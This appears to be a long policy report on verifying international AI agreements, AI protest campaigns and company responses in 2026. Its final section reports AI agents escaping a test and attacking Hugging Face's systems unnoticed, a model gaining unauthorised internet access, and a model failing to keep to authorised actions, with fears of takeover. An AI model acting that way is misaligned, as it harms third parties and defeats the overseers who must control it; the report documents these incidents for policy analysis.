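The pattern of current a chip draws depends on the work it is doing, and a verifier could measure this from outside without trusting the owner's software. In a November preprint, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip. He recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a finished model, and built a detector to flag any current that looked different from those recordings.

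The detector caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. It did this without having been given any examples of cheating, an advantage over earlier detectors, which learned from known examples and did much worse against some disguises not among them.

These results are good, but they come from one chip and a very small model. If each of the 32,500 chips in the example had its own detector with the same error rate, the verifier would get about 3,700 false alarms an hour. It could probably ignore most of them by acting only when thousands of detectors raise the alarm together, as they should in a large run, but Kimpson did not test this. The method also depends on recordings of permitted work, and if the owner has tampered with them, the detector can miss training without any sign that something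 is wrong.

Even a true alarm does not prove that anyone broke the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site, and only later demand a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties.

### Testing the model and listening to the staff

Hardware checks can establish how much training took place, but not whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or whether its safeguards work. Establishing those things requires an independent evaluation, like those government institutes already carry out by agreement with developers. Under a treaty, the evaluator would also have to know that it had received the same model the developer was using.

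Some chips have a feature called confidential computing that could help check compliance. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the evaluator supplies an encrypted test, and the chip signs the result without showing either side the other's secrets. Britain's AI institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect attackers could break current versions, because researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated similar protections.

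Whistleblowers may know things that sensors can't detect. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would need many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so they can spot false declarations. Verifiers would meet employees regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence someone without the verifiers noticing. Anonymity and financial rewards could encourage people to speak up.

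Relying on insiders to report violations is cheap and needs no new technology, but nobody knows how well it would work. A state could give the secret work to a small group of loyal people and watch them closely, and such a group could do more as AI takes over more of the research. A law that protects employees who report their company to their own government also would not necessarily protect an engineer who tells foreign inspectors that the government itself is cheating.

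### Which methods are ready

| Stage | Methods |
|---|---|
| Usable now | On-site inspections, satellite images of large sites, cloud companies' billing records, interviews and whistleblower programmes |
| Prototypes, or possible with ordinary engineering | Chip registries, location checks by signal delay, current sensors, confidential tests of a model |
| Proposals | Tamper-resistant operation counters on chips, verified records of frontier training runs, monitoring of all traffic between chips, chips that need several governments' permission to run |

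Ansari rated 20 hardware methods and found that those a treaty would need most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that reliable counters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated in so few companies.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that governments can often make up for missing verification technology by giving inspectors more access, for example by letting them stay in a data centre. This would partly avoid the delay and make an early agreement technically easier. It would also make the agreement politically harder, because governments that distrust one another would have to accept the most intrusive checks first.

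### What a full agreement might look like

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22. Groups of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, could operate only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.

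The low limit of 16 chips fits the thresholds. At the speed assumed in the example, 16 chips would pass 10^22 operations in about 18 days but would need five years to reach 10^24. Satellites cannot find such small groups of chips, so the draft relies on supply records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections of suspected sites, known as challenge inspections.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared this draft with seven other proposals. Four of the eight limit training, at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, and two of those four also cap how fast a group of chips may compute. The example run would exceed the total allowed by two proposals and the speed allowed by a third, while the fourth would permit it with a licence. The proposals gave most attention to controlling chips in known facilities and less to finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips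 to become impossible first as the computing needed for a violation shrinks.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for the proposed agreement. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

### What existing instruments check

No existing AI instrument comes close to this. Under the EU's AI Act, developers calculate their own computation use, although the Commission can demand access to a model. California's law and the Council of Europe's treaty rely on self-reporting, and the auditor in the White House accord reports to the company's board.

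In April 2026 Ansari reviewed the EU's AI Act, Britain's voluntary testing and a repealed American order that had required developers to report large training runs. None of them had an independent technical way to check how much computation a developer said it had used for training, or to detect training runs the developer had not reported.

The United States and China also lack institutions that could check compliance. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, several American agencies are competing to lead a voluntary evaluation process that began with an executive order in June 2026. China has many ministries with an interest in AI but no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

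### Objections and replies

Verification requires companies and armed forces to let rivals near some of their most valuable secrets, and a sensor meant to detect training could also be used to spy. Supporters reply that both sides can inspect the same simple, open design, take apart random samples and limit what the devices send out. Shavit's proposal would let a wary owner remove the storage and send selected chips to a neutral site. Nuclear arms control provides a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted escorted inspectors and told each other where their weapons were based. These measures reduce the risk of spying but cannot eliminate it, so a government would accept them only if it feared the other side's unchecked AI more than the remaining risk.

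Sovereignty is a stronger objection to chips that stop working unless an outside authority renews their licence. Ansari thinks many states would refuse to let one government hold the power to shut chips down. Several governments could share that power. Baker and colleagues also describe a weaker version, in which a country licenses its own chips while the verifier watches. The verifier would know which chips were running but could not turn them off. An agreement can also do without remote shutdown, but would then have to rely on sanctions and other ordinary pressure.

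Algorithmic progress is harder to address. Scher and colleagues would restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, and check this partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. They dislike this idea but see no other way to keep a ban working. Baker and colleagues think no agreement can permanently stop a given capability from spreading. They aim more modestly to monitor the most advanced AI, so that governments can understand a new danger and prepare defences before many others can reproduce it. This seems more achievable than restricting research, because ideas are much harder to inspect than buildings, but it would only give governments more time.

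Limits on training also don't cover what happens to a model afterwards. A developer can make it more capable by letting it do more computation when it answers (during inference) or by training it a little further. Baker and colleagues would therefore monitor large-scale use as well as training. Scher and colleagues would rather stop before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, because controlling inference would be more intrusive. Neither approach can do much about a stolen or published model running on a few ordinary computers, and Shavit argues that policing people's own machines would be unacceptable.

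Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that an agreement can work even if the two governments distrust each other and are never satisfied that the other is complying. She thinks cheating only has to be likely enough to be discovered, and the consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement is the better choice.

Politicians must decide what chance of detecting a violation is good enough, even if engineers can estimate that chance. According to an article in War on the Rocks, neither side in the 1963 nuclear test-ban talks got its proposed number of inspections from a technical expert. The governments could not agree, so they signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive checks. A similar compromise on AI might cover only the data centres that satellites can see.

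## Public protest and campaigning on AI

Governments will accept inspectors in their data centres, or any other burdensome limit on AI, only if refusing looks worse. Campaigners try to make refusal politically damaging at home. Since 2023 they have collected signatures, gone on hunger strike, marched, briefed legislators and fought the construction of data centres. Some have won local restrictions, but nobody has traced an international obligation on AI to their work.

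### From a grievance to a negotiating position

Protest affects international talks through a long chain of steps, if it affects them at all. People need a grievance, such as fear of losing their jobs or of AI that nobody can control. An organisation gives them a demand, a date and a place to meet. If enough people turn up, politicians learn that they care enough to give up an afternoon, which an opinion poll can't show. People who stayed at home hear about the demand in the news, and some change their minds or start to care more. Voters then press legislators, who worry about losing their seats. Finally, a government asks in international talks for something it had previously opposed.

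| Link | Observed for AI by early December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Grievance | Yes, in many polls |
| Organisation | Yes, in several countries since 2023 |
| Visible numbers | Hundreds at the largest marches |
| Media attention | Yes, sometimes for very small protests |
| Shift in opinion | Concern has grown, but mostly before the marches |
| Pressure on legislators | Public statements and bills, but no known frontier safety law won by protest |
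| Changed national position in talks | None known |

Campaigners can skip some of these links. A group can persuade legislators in private meetings without gathering a crowd, and residents can stop a building permit without changing national opinion. A link can also be present for reasons unrelated to protest, so each one needs separate evidence.

### Petitions and hunger strikes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, which also called for outsiders to be able to verify the pause and for governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. No laboratory paused training, and no government imposed a moratorium.

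The letter may have contributed indirectly to the Bletchley summit, which followed eight months later. But in May 2023 several laboratory heads signed a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI, and the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met three of them that month. His contact with them explains his interest in a summit at least as well as the letter does.

The institute's second large petition, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, appeared in October 2025. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Unlike the 2023 pause, this ban has no end date, and the text does not specify who would decide that the conditions had been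 met.

Signing a petition takes a few seconds, so it is weak evidence of how much someone cares. Very few people took part in the hunger strikes of September 2025, but those who did endured great hardship. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) describes how Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for 30 days, taking only vitamins and electrolytes, and demanded that the company stop racing towards general intelligence. A few days after he began, the filmmaker and former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi started his own strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Several technology publications covered the strikes, but neither company responded.

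### Who counted the crowds

| Date and place | Organisers' count | Count in press reports |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2026, London | 500 over the day | About 300 at the peak |
| March 2026, San Francisco | Nearly 200 | Nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | None known | From over 200 to about 400 |
| 17 September 2026, San Francisco | None known | About two dozen |
| 20 October 2026, more than 50 US sites | No total known | About two dozen at one site, "dozens" at another |
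| November 2026, London | None known | "Hundreds" |
| 19 November 2026, New York and San Francisco | None known | About 30 and about 90 |

PauseAI organised the February march with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies to make binding decisions about AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* called it the biggest AI protest Britain had seen. The two counts in the table are compatible because the organisers also counted people at the discussion held after the march. A PauseAI protest in London the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people.

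Trazzi's group, Stop the AI Race, led the San Francisco marches in March and July. It demands that the head of every major laboratory publicly promise to pause frontier development if all the others credibly do the same. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* gives the same turnout figure for March that Trazzi posted online, so it may not be an independent count. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) reports about 400 people at the July march, but Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* cites the San Francisco Chronicle for a figure of just over 200.

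A September march in San Francisco went past OpenAI and Anthropic to City Hall. Two dozen people took part, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reports that they wanted a global treaty limiting the capabilities of advanced AI and asked the mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency. The mayor is not known to have done so.

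Yeni Şafak reported that PauseAI's British branch brought hundreds of people onto the streets of London in November to demand a pause. The protests of 19 November marked Anthropic's stock market debut. According to El Badil's *احتجاجات في نيويورك وسان فرانسيسكو* (2026), police arrested several people in New York, and a group called Ban RSI demanded a worldwide ban on AI that improves itself at the San Francisco protest.

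These numbers did not grow steadily during 2026, which is surprising after such an alarming summer. One explanation is that the larger marches took place at weekends and the smaller protests on working days.

A Guardian report, which appears as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, says that PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They reached 681 in the week when an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. This is clearer evidence that bad news attracts volunteers than that protest influences events. Volunteers may also take time to start marching, and some never will.

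### The walkouts of 20 October

The walkouts were the first attempt at a nationwide US protest about AI. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a nonprofit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched in August 2026. Participants called for a freeze on new AI development until the public has more say over the technology, a share of its economic benefits and stronger safety protections, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*.

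No independent national count of protesters is known. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported about two dozen people outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, and News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide 'AI freeze' walkout* (2026) reported dozens of students at one New York campus. If 50 sites averaged between 25 and 100 people, the total was between 1,250 and 5,000. This is a rough guess, since one large rally elsewhere would raise it considerably.

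Three days earlier, opponents of Donald Trump had held their fourth "No Kings" day. San Francisco Bay Times' *Fourth Nationwide No Kings Day of Action Focused on Voter Mobilization* (2026) gives an estimate of 9 million participants at about 3,000 events. Even if that estimate is several times too high, many Americans were willing to protest that month, but very few of them protested about AI.

Demands also varied by place. At Florida A&M University, students were mainly worried about surveillance. In Denver, the organiser of the rally outside the state's utilities commission wanted a statewide moratorium and rules for data centres, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' association asked for "educators, not ed-tech", according to Boston 25 News' *From classrooms to State House*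 (2026).

### Briefing legislators one at a time

ControlAI, a nonprofit founded in Britain in 2023, relies mainly on persuasion. Its staff meet legislators, explain how humans might lose control of advanced AI, and ask them to sign a public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. It also helps members of the public write to their representatives.

ControlAI says it had briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians by May 2025, and that about one in three of them publicly supported its campaign. By December that year it had more than 100 supporters in Parliament, from all the main parties. Their names are public, so outsiders can check this result. But signing requires little of a legislator, and most of the signatories held no government office. No British law on frontier AI is known to have followed.

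Protest groups also lobby politicians. PauseAI organised the letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. It can back its lobbying with a protest outside the building, which ControlAI usually can't, though a crowd of a few dozen may not add much.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* quotes Sanders in support of its own demand. The bill came nearly seven weeks before the walkout, so the walkout did not lead to it. Congress was not known to have passed the bill by early December, but campaigners can now ask other members to support a specific text.

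### Refused permits and moratoria

Local campaigns against data centres have won the clearest binding results. A city council can refuse to rezone land, and the refusal takes effect without action by Congress, a company or another country. The campaigners also live near the site and help elect the officials who make the decision.

| Place | Decision | Main complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Tucson, Arizona, August 2025 | Council refused to annex land for a large project | Water and electricity use, secrecy |
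| St. Charles, Missouri, August 2025 | One-year moratorium on new data centres | Risk to drinking water, secrecy |
| Chandler, Arizona, December 2025 | Council rejected a proposed data centre | Noise, resources, few jobs |

The research project Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked or delayed about $98 billion of American data centre projects in the second quarter of 2025. Most of that sum was for delayed projects, some of which developers might have delayed anyway. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause on very large data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it.

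In all three local decisions, residents objected to what the data centre would do to their town, and they would have had much the same complaints about one that wasn't used for AI. Preventing dangerous AI capabilities or loss of control was not among the main reasons for any of the decisions.

A developer can often satisfy the neighbours without making AI any safer. After Tucson refused, the project's developer switched to a cooling system that needs far less water and continued outside the city limits. Neither change limits the models trained there. Local refusals could still slow frontier AI if enough of them made large sites scarce, but the example run in the previous section needs only about 45 megawatts, so a developer needs just one place willing to host it.

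Parents have had similar success in schools. New York City has banned generative AI for many elementary and middle school pupils for a year, and Google announced on 3 November 2026 that it would turn off its AI tools for school systems unless administrators chose to turn them on. Mother Jones' *Stop stealing our imaginations* (2026) describes parents' rallies in seven cities just over a week later. The rallies came too late to have caused Google's decision, but earlier restrictions by New York and Los Angeles, both Google customers, may well have. The parents were concerned about learning, creativity and harmful chatbots. They had an advantage over the marchers outside OpenAI because a public body that buys the product could act on their demand.

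### What the pollsters asked

| Pollster and date | Question, paraphrased | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | Should government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development is slower, or put speed first even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% put speed first |
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited, more concerned, or equally both? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
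| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed, if at all? | 64% not until proven safe and controllable, or never |
| NBC News, March 2026 | Do the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, or the reverse? | 57% said the risks |

The four polls, all of Americans, suggest that a clear majority wants rules and that at least half are worried, but they measure different things. The Future of Life Institute's question is closest to the marchers' demand, which the institute itself campaigns for. "Until proven safe" is also easy to agree with, because the question leaves out the possible downsides of waiting and what China might do meanwhile. Gallup's question is better in this respect because it includes the possibility that safety rules may slow development.

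None of these questions shows what people mean by danger. UA.News' *More than 50 US cities protest against AI development* cites a France 24 report that 71 percent of Americans expect AI to cause job losses, but it does not name the poll. Someone worried about job losses might prefer retraining or a tax over a treaty on frontier models.

Protest probably did not create this concern. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38 percent in late 2022 to 52 percent in the summer of 2023, then stayed roughly level until 2025. ChatGPT became popular during those months, and the pause letter appeared midway through them, but the larger marches came about three years later. Campaigners still have to persuade an already worried public to treat that worry as urgent.

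### AI in the November 2026 elections

The AI industry's preparations for the midterm elections suggest that it saw voters as a possible threat. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that can raise unlimited sums, reported raising $125 million in the second half of 2025. Much of it came from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, and from the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The network planned to punish candidates who favoured strict rules, as the cryptocurrency industry had done in 2024.

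*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which reports that the two largest AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries and helped defeat one of their targets. They then largely stopped, and only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. The Intercept argues that the industry retreated when it saw how voters felt about AI and data centres. That is plausible, but donors also get more influence for their money in primaries, where fewer people vote.

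Before the election, polls suggested that AI still ranked low among the issues that decide votes. According to HR NEWS, the anger about data centres had more to do with electricity bills than with abstract fears. Later voter surveys linked the Democrats' victory in both chambers partly to AI and data centres. These findings are compatible, because people who wouldn't name AI as their main issue may still vote against a politician over an electricity bill they blame on it. Something similar had happened in Georgia a year earlier, when Democrats won two seats on the commission that regulates electricity after a campaign about rising bills and data centres.

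But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and millions of people had been protesting against Trump for other reasons, so the result is not a mandate for pausing AI. Even a sympathetic Congress could do little directly about international talks. It can hold hearings and pass laws, but it can't make the president negotiate a treaty, and two thirds of the Senate would have to approve any treaty he negotiated.

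### The argument over mass protest

Supporters of mass protest argue that the alternatives are weak. Summits have produced declarations, and companies have rewritten their pledges when competition made them inconvenient. Politicians constantly hear from AI companies, which can spend tens of millions of dollars on elections. On this view, only a large number of angry voters can outweigh that money. *Irreplaceable* cites June 1982, when about a million people gathered in New York to demand a nuclear freeze, and claims that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink".

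The movement still has far to go, as the October walkouts were probably hundreds of times smaller than the 1982 march. Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI's British branch, told Transformer in early 2026 that the London march would look "tiny compared to what comes next". Aleesa Carbo, a student at the July march, argued more modestly that demonstrations alone may not bring change but can lead people to contact their representatives. Whether they do so is a fairer test for a young movement, but nobody has published data on letters and meetings for these marches.

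Small protests can attract attention. Pull the Plug has only about 300 members, but when one of them stood on a chair and made a speech at a London AI conference, her video received 153,000 likes on Instagram. Such attention takes little effort to get, though a legislator cannot tell from it how many constituents would change their vote.

Both campaigners and critics are divided over the movement's mixed demands. Transformer reported that a crowd in London included illustrators who objected to companies copying their work, people worried about water, and a man who feared extinction. Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that this variety was a strength, because people with such different concerns had all concluded that AI should slow down. The coalition can unite around that general demand, but it would be harder to hold together if a government offered something specific,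 such as mandatory safety tests, which would do nothing for the illustrators, or better copyright law, which would not address loss of control.

Campaigners also risk making AI safety a partisan cause. Irreplaceable's 18 partner groups include Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE, and some of the New York protesters on 19 November wanted to abolish the federal immigration enforcement agency as well as freeze AI. Conservatives who might support a treaty could easily decide this movement isn't for them. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Eastman (2026) had already dismissed the September protests as manufactured. The movement's funding lends some support to that accusation, since Pull the Plug's main backer is an anonymous person who works in the AI industry, and technology insiders fund several other campaigns.

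Hunter Glenn, an organiser of the September march, argues that AI safety should be bipartisan. Public concern seems to be so far, since Pew found nearly equal shares of Republicans and Democrats more concerned than excited about AI. The superintelligence statement also attracted signatures from both the left and the nationalist right. But concern about climate change was once less partisan in the United States too, and a movement whose organisers and allies come mostly from one side could make AI safety more partisan in the same way.

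The choice of tactics adds to this problem. PauseAI doesn't allow civil disobedience, and Reichstadter co-founded a separate group, Stop AI, partly so that he could use it. Pull the Plug interrupts industry dinners. Disruptive protests get more coverage per participant, but they let opponents talk about the disruption instead of AI.

Nearly all of this pressure falls on a few democracies, which is the hardest objection for an international campaign to answer. PauseAI has groups in 17 countries, but the Chinese government would not permit an independent mass movement to march on DeepSeek's offices. If protest slowed only American companies, Chinese ones might catch up. The movement is patchy even in Europe. srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* reported that nobody had yet organised a protest against AI in Croatia.

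The protest group Stop the AI Race asks each AI company to pause only if the others do too, and it wants the pause to include China. Existing models could stay in use while researchers moved to safety work and narrower applications. These terms make the demand easier for an executive to accept. In January 2026, when an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, about a collective pause, he replied "I think so". But like the companies' own conditional offers to pause, the demand relies on others agreeing to stop, so the marchers still depend on the diplomacy whose slowness led them to protest.

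### No traceable international obligation

No treaty, declaration or bilateral agreement on frontier AI is known to owe its terms to public protest. Leaders signed the September 2026 Call for Control of Frontier AI Models four days after the San Francisco march, but they cited cases of AI systems breaking into real systems, not demonstrations. An appeal from 20 countries would have taken longer than that to prepare. The main terms of the November declaration in Paris resembled what governments had been asking for since Bletchley.

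No government is known to have changed its position in AI talks because of a march, petition or hunger strike. The American position matters most for a treaty, and it moved little in the direction the protesters wanted. When Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies in September 2026, after the movement's busiest summer, he asked them to police themselves.

The long campaign against autonomous weapons got further by working with friendly governments inside a formal negotiation, where its demands could become draft text. Frontier AI has no such negotiation yet, so a campaigner who wins over a foreign minister can ask for a speech or a signature on a declaration, but not for an amendment to a draft treaty.

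## What changed company and government behaviour in 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, held back models and promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Serious security incidents, warnings from staff, protests, UN speeches and new European enforcement powers all came within the same few months. The incidents were probably the main cause of OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic's reasons for slowing down are less clear. No government is known to have accepted a new binding international duty as a result.

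### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI reviews its models' activity and notifies over 100 organisations |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a pause in part of its training | The pause lasts two weeks |
| 31 August | Anthropic announces a pause in its riskier training and in outside cyber tests | The pause lasts several weeks |
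| Early September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning | His post gets 153 million views in 36 hours |
| 12 September | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower progress and pledges to admit evaluators | OpenAI makes the same pledge |
| 14 September | Donald Trump and the Chinese foreign ministry dismiss a slowdown | The two governments agree later that month to talk about AI risks |
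| Late September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models after another incident | Training resumes on 1 October |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI had planned to release it in October |
| 15 October | Anthropic announces that six METR employees have access to its offices and systems | The arrangement still stands in early December |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model and a 14-day waiting period | Both still stand in early December |

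Common Dreams reported that in the July breach, OpenAI's models got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face's systems over several days, and that nobody noticed until Hugging Face raised the alarm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later reported other hacking incidents.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's August pause came a few weeks after the breach and before Coxon's resignation, Amodei's essay and the European Commission's first formal requests for information, so none of those three can have caused it. The September pause followed an incident in which a research model gained limited internet access it was not supposed to have. OpenAI gave that incident as its reason and used the time to strengthen its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A company whose agents break into other people's systems has legal and commercial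 reasons to stop them even without public protest.

No regulator is known to have ordered either pause. The incident reports that OpenAI and Anthropic filed with the European Commission were the clearest response to a legal duty in these months.

Other developers' responses varied. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, and Anthropic also paused some of its work in August. Google had reported incidents too, but it carried on releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a republished article and so a fairly weak source, counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. An incident alone was evidently not enough to make a developer pause. The severity of the incident and the number of people who heard about it may have mattered.

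OpenAI decided for itself when its defences were good enough to resume training, and did not disclose until 23 October that training had restarted three weeks earlier. On 22 October, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

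Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the more demanding change, because OpenAI earns nothing from a finished model until customers can use it. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. That is a technical reason, but a company still has to decide how bad a test result must be before it cancels a release. OpenAI made that decision in the same month as a second incident, a much-publicised resignation at a rival and a debate at the UN. These events may well have lowered the risk it would accept, though only its internal messages could show that.

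### Did employees move the executives?

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A few hours later Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, estimated that AI had a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade.

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) a few days after the resignation. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He did not cite the resignation or any protest as a reason, but he evidently knew of the employees' open letter called "Pacing the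 Frontier", because he linked that phrase to its website.

An executive has an obvious motive not to say that a resignation made him act, so his silence about Coxon proves little. Some evidence also suggests that AI companies care what researchers think of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few people. Researchers who leave in protest could presumably have a similar effect.

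However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing had been a primary topic at his company "in recent weeks", which suggests that the discussion began before Coxon resigned. Most likely, the incidents and the speed of progress persuaded the executives, and the resignation made it harder for them to delay speaking publicly.

Several other executives praised the essay without promising much. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said it pointed to "the right path forward". Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang thought a company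 unsure of a product's safety should not release it.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It would wait longer if its security and safety work was not ready. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said that no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself "to a higher standard of safety".

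This delay, which no law required, is the best candidate for a pause that honoured a pledge. It fits the September essay, although Anthropic firmly committed there only to letting evaluators in.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The October walkouts took place only six days earlier, so they are unlikely to have caused the delay. Anthropic had also held back its Mythos model from February to June, before the Hugging Face breach, so it might have accepted a further delay of six weeks even without the summer's incidents.

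Google's releases and OpenAI's return to training suggest that industry-wide pressure did not cause this delay, since Anthropic's rivals faced the same pressure. The cause probably lies inside Anthropic, in its leaders' beliefs, its staff or its preparations for selling shares. The share sale is a reason for some suspicion. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first essay, and two more models ten days before it started trading on 19 November. It postponed a model that customers were not yet expecting, while releasing products that could bring in money that season. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

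Outsiders cannot check the delay directly because none of them had seen the November date. The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay was real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. METR's staff inside the company would also be well placed to find out.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay looks shorter when compared with Anthropic's own pace. On 5 November METR published an analysis, described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if the company had stopped all its work for six weeks, which is far more than it did, the other 46 weeks of the year at double speed would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old rate.

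Anthropic's other new rule looks even smaller. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The mathematician Olle Häggström mocks the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), and asks readers to imagine that dangerous capability is six model generations away. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every developer, which would add about a year to a year and a half over the same six generations, so he is asking the law to require far more than his company has promised on its own.

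### Letting evaluators in

In September Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" to outsiders who would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He called this the key step for making any promise about pace verifiable.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic would pay for Accenture's work, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The same day, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop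 AI from going rogue*, so it does not meet that condition. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

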